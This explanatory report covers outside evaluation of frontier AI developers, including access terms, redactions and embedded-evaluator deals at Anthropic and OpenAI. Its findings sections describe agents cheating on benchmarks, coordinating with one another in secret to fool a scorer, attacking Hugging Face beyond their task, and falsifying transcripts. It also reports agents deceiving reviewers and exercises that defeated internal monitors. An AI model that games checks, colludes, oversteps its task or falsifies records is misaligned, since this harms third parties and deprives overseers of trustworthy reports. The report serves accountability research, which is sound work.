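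An overall grade can also fail to show that a company has cut back its safety commitments. Anthropic got a C+ in each of the last two editions of the index, even though it dropped its pledge to pause after the first of them. The index does criticise the change in its written findings, and says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened similar pledges. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which predates the change.

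Both graders have some stake in the grades they give. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and G42 then came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this, and a framework written with its help would naturally fit its criteria. On two of the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index*, companies gain marks for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This probably changes the grades only slightly, but a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

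A more serious weakness is that both depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. SaferAI takes a framework at face value, so it can overrate a company that breaks good promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Tegan Maharaj, a professor at HEC Montréal who has served on the index's panel, told TIME after an earlier edition that the industry needed independent oversight and could not rely solely on in-house evaluations.

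### Products that people already use

Consumer groups tend to ask whether a product is safe for the person using it, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that has reviewed films and games for parents since 2003, now also reviews chatbots. Its testers use accounts set up for teenagers, raise subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and use their findings to produce a risk rating for families. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published a yearly survey of dangerous toys for about four decades, has started testing toys that contain chatbots. Its staff ask the toys about things like knives and matches, and check the parental controls and how the toys handle children's voice recordings.

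Newcomers are also testing released models for risks closer to the ones METR studies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Projects like this can download and test such models even if their developers never invite outside testers.

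### Rules for the testers

Three bodies work on how outside testing should be done. The AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, and its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. The evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and must be free to choose the scope and methods and decide how to present the findings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage after he left OpenAI, works on how AI companies should be audited. The Frontier Model Forum, which developers fund, publishes guidance on how developers should test. It can spread good habits among its members, but it is unlikely to announce that one of them has tested too little.

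*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AEF-1 standard assumes evaluators already have enough access for its conditions to apply. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. In the African projects, groups that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, money or model access the tests needed were at most partly independent. The organisations described in this section are mostly American or European, and they are likely to look first for the harms they know best.

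### Did the cuts bring them in?

The earliest cut described above came in February 2025, when Britain narrowed its institute's remit. Only two of the organisations were founded after that.

| What brought them into this work | Organisations, with the year each began |
|---|---|
| Concern about advanced AI or pandemics | Redwood Research (2021), METR (2022), SecureBio (early 2020s), Apollo Research (2023), Transluce (2024) |
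| Paying customers | Faculty (2014), Scale AI (2016, with safety evaluations from 2023), Irregular (2023), Goodfire (2024) |
| No public body was comparing developers' safety practices | SaferAI's ratings (2024), the *AI Safety Index* (2024) |
| Chatbots reached children | Common Sense Media and the US PIRG Education Fund, both long established |
| A wish for common rules | Frontier Model Forum (2023), AI Evaluator Forum (2025), AVERI (2026) |

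METR's team started work about a year before the British and American governments set up their institutes, so it can't have begun as a replacement for them. SaferAI comes closer to filling a gap. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that its ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments did such assessments themselves. But he said this in October 2024, days after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate AI, and he was referring to work that governments had never done. Scale signed its agreement with the American centre before the government changed the centre's mission, and DualChem adds to the centre's capacity rather than replacing something it had lost.

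The AI Evaluator Forum and AVERI appeared after the first cuts and may have been a response to them. But both are mainly concerned with the terms on which outsiders get access, which evaluators had reason to complain about even when developers were doing plenty of testing themselves. The growing interest in outside testing since the summer of 2026 seems to come more from the Hugging Face attack than from any cut.

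An organisation can make up for a cut even if it wasn't founded in response to it. When the American centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, METR's and Apollo's publications became a larger part of what Americans can read about American models, although neither group had done anything new. The strongest case of filling a gap is probably the grading of companies' safety pledges, because somebody has to record which ones have been dropped, and the graders do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the latest index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

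### What nobody has taken over

OpenAI reportedly ran its full fine-tuning tests only on older models, and no outside group appears to have run them on the newest ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, the deepest access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was to a version without safety training or filters. Such access doesn't let a tester fine-tune the model.

No one has clearly taken over testing for bias either. University researchers still test released models for it, but none of GPT-5's private testers focused on discrimination. Google said that its unnamed testers covered "societal risk", which may include bias.

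Private evaluators can publish their own findings about American models, but not what the American centre learns in classified tests, and their reports lack a government's authority.

The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Anthropic restore its dropped promise to pause, but has no power to make the company do so.

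## How does an outside evaluation work, and how much access does it get?

An outside evaluation of an unreleased model usually starts with the developer and the evaluator negotiating what the evaluator will study, who will do the work and what they may see. The evaluator then runs tests, interprets the results and writes a report, which the developer normally reads before the public does. Developers have most of the say at the start and end of this process, and evaluators have most of it in between.

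### Agreeing the terms

The scope of an outside evaluation varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four companies rather than four models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whatever the companies were about to release. That schedule fits METR's argument that a model can be dangerous before the public has used it. In its current work with Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a single risk report.

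An outside evaluator can propose what to study, but the developer has to agree. In October 2026 METR published a method for working out the worst behaviour that could plausibly come from a developer's AI agents. A month later OpenAI agreed to let METR study misbehaviour in one large training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI chose that scope, though METR sets its own priorities within it.

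Developers often approve the evaluator's staff as well. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must review the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Developers have a decent reason to do this, because someone working inside a developer could steal a model or take secrets to a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. But a developer could also use its power to screen staff to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if that had happened.

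The developer may also decide which of its employees the evaluator can question. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These conversations matter because documents rarely record why someone dropped a test or ignored a warning.

The developer decides which models, documents and systems an outside evaluator can access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its evaluation, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes refusing a little embarrassing for OpenAI, though readers still won't know what Transluce would have found.

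### Levels of access

"Access" covers several things that don't always go together. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. The paper proposes three access levels: AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

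A black-box tester has much the same access as a customer. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's workings. One of the most useful parts is the raw chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A tester who reads only the answers could easily miss this, but the chain of thought might include a remark that the task looks artificial. With white-box access, a tester can examine the numbers inside the model and the calculations it performs, fine-tune the model to search for hidden abilities, or look for internal patterns that accompany deception.

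Employee-like access covers the company as much as the model, and includes training code, monitoring records and conversations with colleagues. A tester with full access to a model's internals might still not know that managers had overruled staff who wanted to delay it. Talking to staff could reveal this, but a tester who could do only that would have no way to run experiments.

Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit can justify on a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, an auditor examines an AI system for a limited time. AAL-2 and AAL-3 each involve deeper access and less reliance on the developer's word than the level before. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most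 advanced developers.

No outside evaluation so far seems close to AAL-4. When METR staff reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, they had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many claims. They said their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Even very deep access has this weakness if the developer chooses what reviewers see.

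### Running the tests

Evaluators generally have the most freedom at this stage. OpenAI describes its outside laboratory work as open-ended testing, in which teams use their own methods to judge a capability. In a typical test of an AI agent, the evaluator gives the model a task, tools such as a command line, and a limit on computing power. A program called a scaffold carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it.

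The first score often understates what the model can do. The model may have misused a tool or run out of computing power, so the evaluator changes the instructions, improves the scaffold and tries again. This process, called elicitation, aims to find the best performance a skilled and persistent user could get. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of five. A tester who allows a single attempt will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

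METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and it expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. When a developer shortens the testing period, the model therefore tends to look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

o3 also illustrates how a tester can overstate a danger. METR noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, for instance to get a high score without doing the task. A tester who saw only the scores could mistake this for skill and report that the model was more capable than it was. The same tester would miss that the model cheats, which may be the more worrying fact. Reading the full record of each attempt helps to prevent both mistakes.

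Access to a developer's records matters most for rare behaviour. If a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 runs, an outside tester who does 500 runs has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. The developer may already hold records of 100,000 runs from training, which would contain about ten cases. With those records, the tester could find the problem without running the model, provided that a person or software can pick out ten bad runs from 100,000.

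Access to a huge archive is useful, but evaluators can't check much of it in less than a week. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to work at its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, Mother Jones reports.

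Government testers face similar limits. The British institute could not check the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Sometimes evaluators work from documents and run few or no tests. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report from February 2026, METR saw passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to about two dozen questions. This takes fewer resources than testing and can still be useful. METR, for example, concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But reviewers who work this way depend on what the developer wrote down and on asking the right questions.

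### What the developer can remove

Before publication the developer reads the draft and may ask for redactions. Most agreements let it protect commercial secrets and information that could help an attacker. But the facts a company most wants to keep from competitors, such as how it trained a model, are often the ones readers need to judge the risk.

Anthropic used this right heavily in autumn 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast the company was improving its models, using interviews with staff and data about training, computing power and unreleased models. It found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,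 accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

His argument is reasonable up to a point, because publishing a recipe for faster AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the public would have to trust the developer to decide what is too dangerous to publish, even though the developer has a lot of money at stake. The private material also changed METR's assessment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one understated how much the company was speeding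 up. An evaluator with only the public report would probably have underestimated the pace.

One partial remedy for redactions is to let an outsider read the unredacted report and comment on what was removed. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. The public then has an outsider's word, not only the company's, that the redactions were needed. METR published its review nine days after Anthropic sent it that version of the report, so the check need not take long.

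Evaluators have different degrees of control over what they publish. In an exercise with four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each one. The companies approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report, which METR then wrote itself. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything from its current review. An evaluator in that position can still help the developer improve its work, even if the developer keeps the findings private.

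### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

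Anthropic named Accenture as a partner on 18 September and announced its terms with METR on 15 October. It now has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

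| Term | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Not stated | Not stated; led by its AI business, Faculty |
| Duration | No end date stated | One chapter of one report, with possible expansion | Investment planned over five years |
| Access | Internal tools, company hardware and office space, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow | Employee-like access is the aim; more limited at first |
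| Staff interviews | Employees may share information as with a colleague, with set exceptions | Not stated | Direct contact with employees planned |
| Pay | METR uses its own money | Not stated | Anthropic pays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may criticise the cuts | Anthropic controls publication | Not stated |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not settled |

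METR's six staff can't see customer data or legally privileged material. The model's architecture, or basic design, is also off limits by default because evaluators may work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture after an internal check when the matter is important enough. The six must also keep the work from their METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the rest of METR from catching mistakes.

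Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and the two bargained hard over the terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

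OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in which four organisations will study different questions. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults, to see how much they miss. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Goodfire will use its interpretability software to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

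| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Not stated; OpenAI approves them | Not stated | Interpretability researchers; number not stated |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access | Code, data, training results and intermediate models relevant to the four claims | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
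| Staff interviews | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Approved researchers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | Not stated | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | None, as METR takes no payment for evaluations | Not stated |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
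| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings after redaction | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish results only about released models. If it finds something alarming in the internal model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it can't tell the public. This is a large gap, because outsiders can't test internal models themselves.

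Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee tells evaluators something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact. It could also let OpenAI keep a true but awkward remark out of the report if no document backs it up.

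Some access to developers' systems comes outside these agreements. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research then did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises had a narrow, clear target, and METR reports that the testers found new weaknesses in both companies' systems. Developers can fairly argue that a short project with good access can be worth more than an office placement with no particular task.

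### Measured against the evaluators' own conditions

METR's report on four companies was among the first to use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's general standard, and Transluce will use it to record the terms of its work at OpenAI. For embedded evaluators, the signatories of the forum's September letter asked for five further things:

- **Independence:** evaluators keep full editorial control, no developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find.
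- **Variety:** each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators can say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Openness:** evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the board. Redaction is limited in time and restricted to a few critical interests.
- **Protection from retaliation:** evaluators are reasonably safe from lawsuits, and from losing their funding, if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
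- **Access:** evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged employees have for similar work, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's agreement with Anthropic does best on access and editorial control. It still falls short of the letter's standard because Anthropic by default withholds model architecture, which isn't customer data. SecureBio clearly lacks editorial control. Accenture probably isn't independent in the letter's sense because it has other commercial ties to Anthropic. Being paid wouldn't disqualify it as long as the payment didn't depend on its findings.

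OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations that have quite different skills. thezvi calls all four good picks but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Hiring experts to debug its training may well make a company safer, but it isn't the same as letting someone check the company's claims and tell the public.

On openness, the letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is much broader, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also goes beyond what the letter allows. In OpenAI's favour, Transluce can take concerns directly to the board's safety committee and say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

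The announced terms offer little protection from retaliation. OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not withhold data or demand redactions just because the material makes the company look bad, but it doesn't have to invite Apollo back. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it will be writing its report while the details of a second, deeper assessment in early 2027 are still open. The risk of losing access might lead it to soften its wording. METR is in a similar position. It accepts no payment but, according to KSL, uses access and computing tokens from developers for its evaluations and research.

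### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

OpenAI has opened more of its systems than it used to. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the programme as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. But Transluce wrote that its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce negotiated the terms and had reason to describe them favourably, which makes its statement about their limits more credible.

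Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees who think the company has something to hide are the ones an evaluator most needs to hear from, and this rule could discourage them from making contact.

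Another objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although that was one of the main jobs Amodei had described for embedded evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, argued that embedded auditing needs true employee-level access and that hiring someone for a specific job doesn't provide it. He thinks Altman made an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly.

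The main disagreement is probably over whether to fix the evaluator's question in advance. A fixed question lets the evaluator plan good experiments and the developer limit what it exposes. But the developer has to know beforehand which questions are worth asking, and many of the worst surprises come from places nobody thought to look. METR can choose what to search for in the OpenAI training run it examines, but it can't follow a lead into a different run. An ordinary member of OpenAI's safety staff could at least ask a colleague about it.

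OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary accord with the White House, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. That is a more modest promise than Altman's, and OpenAI may well have kept it.

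The argument about standards has some merit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same observation in September, and nobody has enough experience yet to know how much access is worth its risks. A careful company might reasonably start with short pilots. But when OpenAI announced its terms, the evaluators' letter had been public for two months and Anthropic's agreement with METR for one month, so OpenAI had examples to copy or improve on. A lack of standards can explain why it was unsure about details such as the length of a redaction period, but the meaning of "employee-like" is fairly clear.

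On an ordinary reading of the phrase, OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge by the start of December. It is harder to say whether the company has abandoned it. Critics such as Nathan Calvin consider the four projects reasonable if they lead to wider access. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. The assessment would include more models and information on how test results affect decisions to release them.

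## What have outside evaluators found?

Most of outside evaluators' findings so far come from work that began before the agreements of autumn 2026. METR did the largest share of that work, including an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents and a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. In both cases the developer already knew the main facts, and METR explained them or told the public what the developer had left out.

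### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents had a task they could not complete honestly.

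Some of the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, based on their reading of the paper describing ExploitGym. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check. Eventually they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

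About 700 agents took part in the attack, a little under 60% of those that used the message board. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, some only briefly. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but joined anyway, apparently because the results would be useful to the group. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little remaining computing budget to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. Testing one agent at a time might have revealed plenty of cheating but would have missed the cooperation.

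METR also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small tests, and whenever the agents explained their interest in tampering, their target was the automated scorer rather than a human reader. But evaluators rely on these transcripts, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

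### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators could see this much partly because OpenAI kept inviting them back. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts, including some of the original ones, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. In the extra days they corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. Until the last visit they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage of some project rather than part of an agent's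 name.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made some bad mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was.

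About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The counts of agents and messages are probably right, because they come mainly from searches that a person can check. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because the investigators often could not read enough of a transcript to verify GPT-5.6 Sol's account of it.

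OpenAI also limited the questions to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it has said publicly that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they broke further into its own systems after 13 July. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work and how the behaviour arose in training, which was left to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had recently called for independent investigations that would cover causes as well as events, and had acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. OpenAI's invitation came quickly, while its own staff were still working out what had happened.

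The redactions seem to have done little damage to the published report. OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in their private report, and removed some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. METR said OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR acknowledges that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but stands by the findings.

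OpenAI already knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the public knew because Hugging Face had published its own account. Without METR's work, people would probably have learned much less about how the agents cooperated, why they joined in and how they tampered with records. OpenAI published a report the same day as METR, but that report drew on METR's work, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have disclosed on its own.

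After the incident, OpenAI shut down the unreleased model and restricted access to it, so METR could not run experiments on it. A later agreement for METR to study one large training run may reveal more about the causes. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting production that METR and Redwood Research found in its internal monitoring in July and August 2026, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

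### How often agents cheat

METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR had already published some evidence on that question in May, in its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covered February and March 2026 and combined METR's own judgement with non-public information from all four.

According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of METR's report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases. METR also analysed 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour. About 25 involved deception, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on a closer look. In one example, from an Anthropic system card, an agent that had cheated on a problem widened the margin of error on its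 answer so that the result would look plausible to a human reviewer.

The 16% is a share of apparent successes, not of all attempts. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks and appear to succeed at 50. At least eight of those successes would involve cheating, so the honest success rate would be 42% at most. The agents would be less capable than their scores suggested, and less trustworthy. METR drew the figure of 25 out of 44 from cases where something had already gone wrong, so it does not mean that agents deceive people more than half the time.

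The developers must have known about some of these incidents, since at least one came from a company's own system card. But companies do not normally see each other's private records, so the comparison was probably new to all four. An outsider could have found a few of the cases in system cards, but could hardly have made the same comparison without METR's access.

It is harder to identify anything the companies did as a result. Two months after METR reported that agents often cheat on long, difficult tasks, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark with many impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. METR's report had described the tendency behind the attack on Hugging Face, though it didn't predict the attack itself. METR had also found in May that agents had much worse judgement than human experts, but it still had to rely on agents in July because it had no other way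 to get through the transcripts in time.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, examined the pace of development rather than misbehaviour. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The worry is that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, people will have less and less time to check that each is safe.

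In its public risk report from August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

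METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Besides the data on training and unreleased models, Anthropic provided staff numbers and surveys of how much AI helped its employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company declined to provide information that METR wanted.

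The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose on that index before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
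| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with AI | About 12 times |

These figures are better evidence that Anthropic has sped up than that it has doubled its pace. Every estimate is above one, but the lowest is only just above it. METR attributes the figure of 1.4 either to the index understating Anthropic's earlier progress or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Infobae adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index also favours tasks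 whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automating more of the research is already making it faster still.

The employees' estimate of 12 came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. It also measures coding speed rather than overall progress. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, or may spend the time saved on less important work.

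METR's access made the most difference with the unreleased models. The data included three that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise carried on at the old pace. An outsider with only the released models could reasonably argue that, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

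METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI still helped mainly as an assistant and had not yet made the most important contributions on its own. METR also found no convincing sign that a shortage of data, computing power or research ideas would slow progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its weaker conclusions, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements.

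### What readers could check

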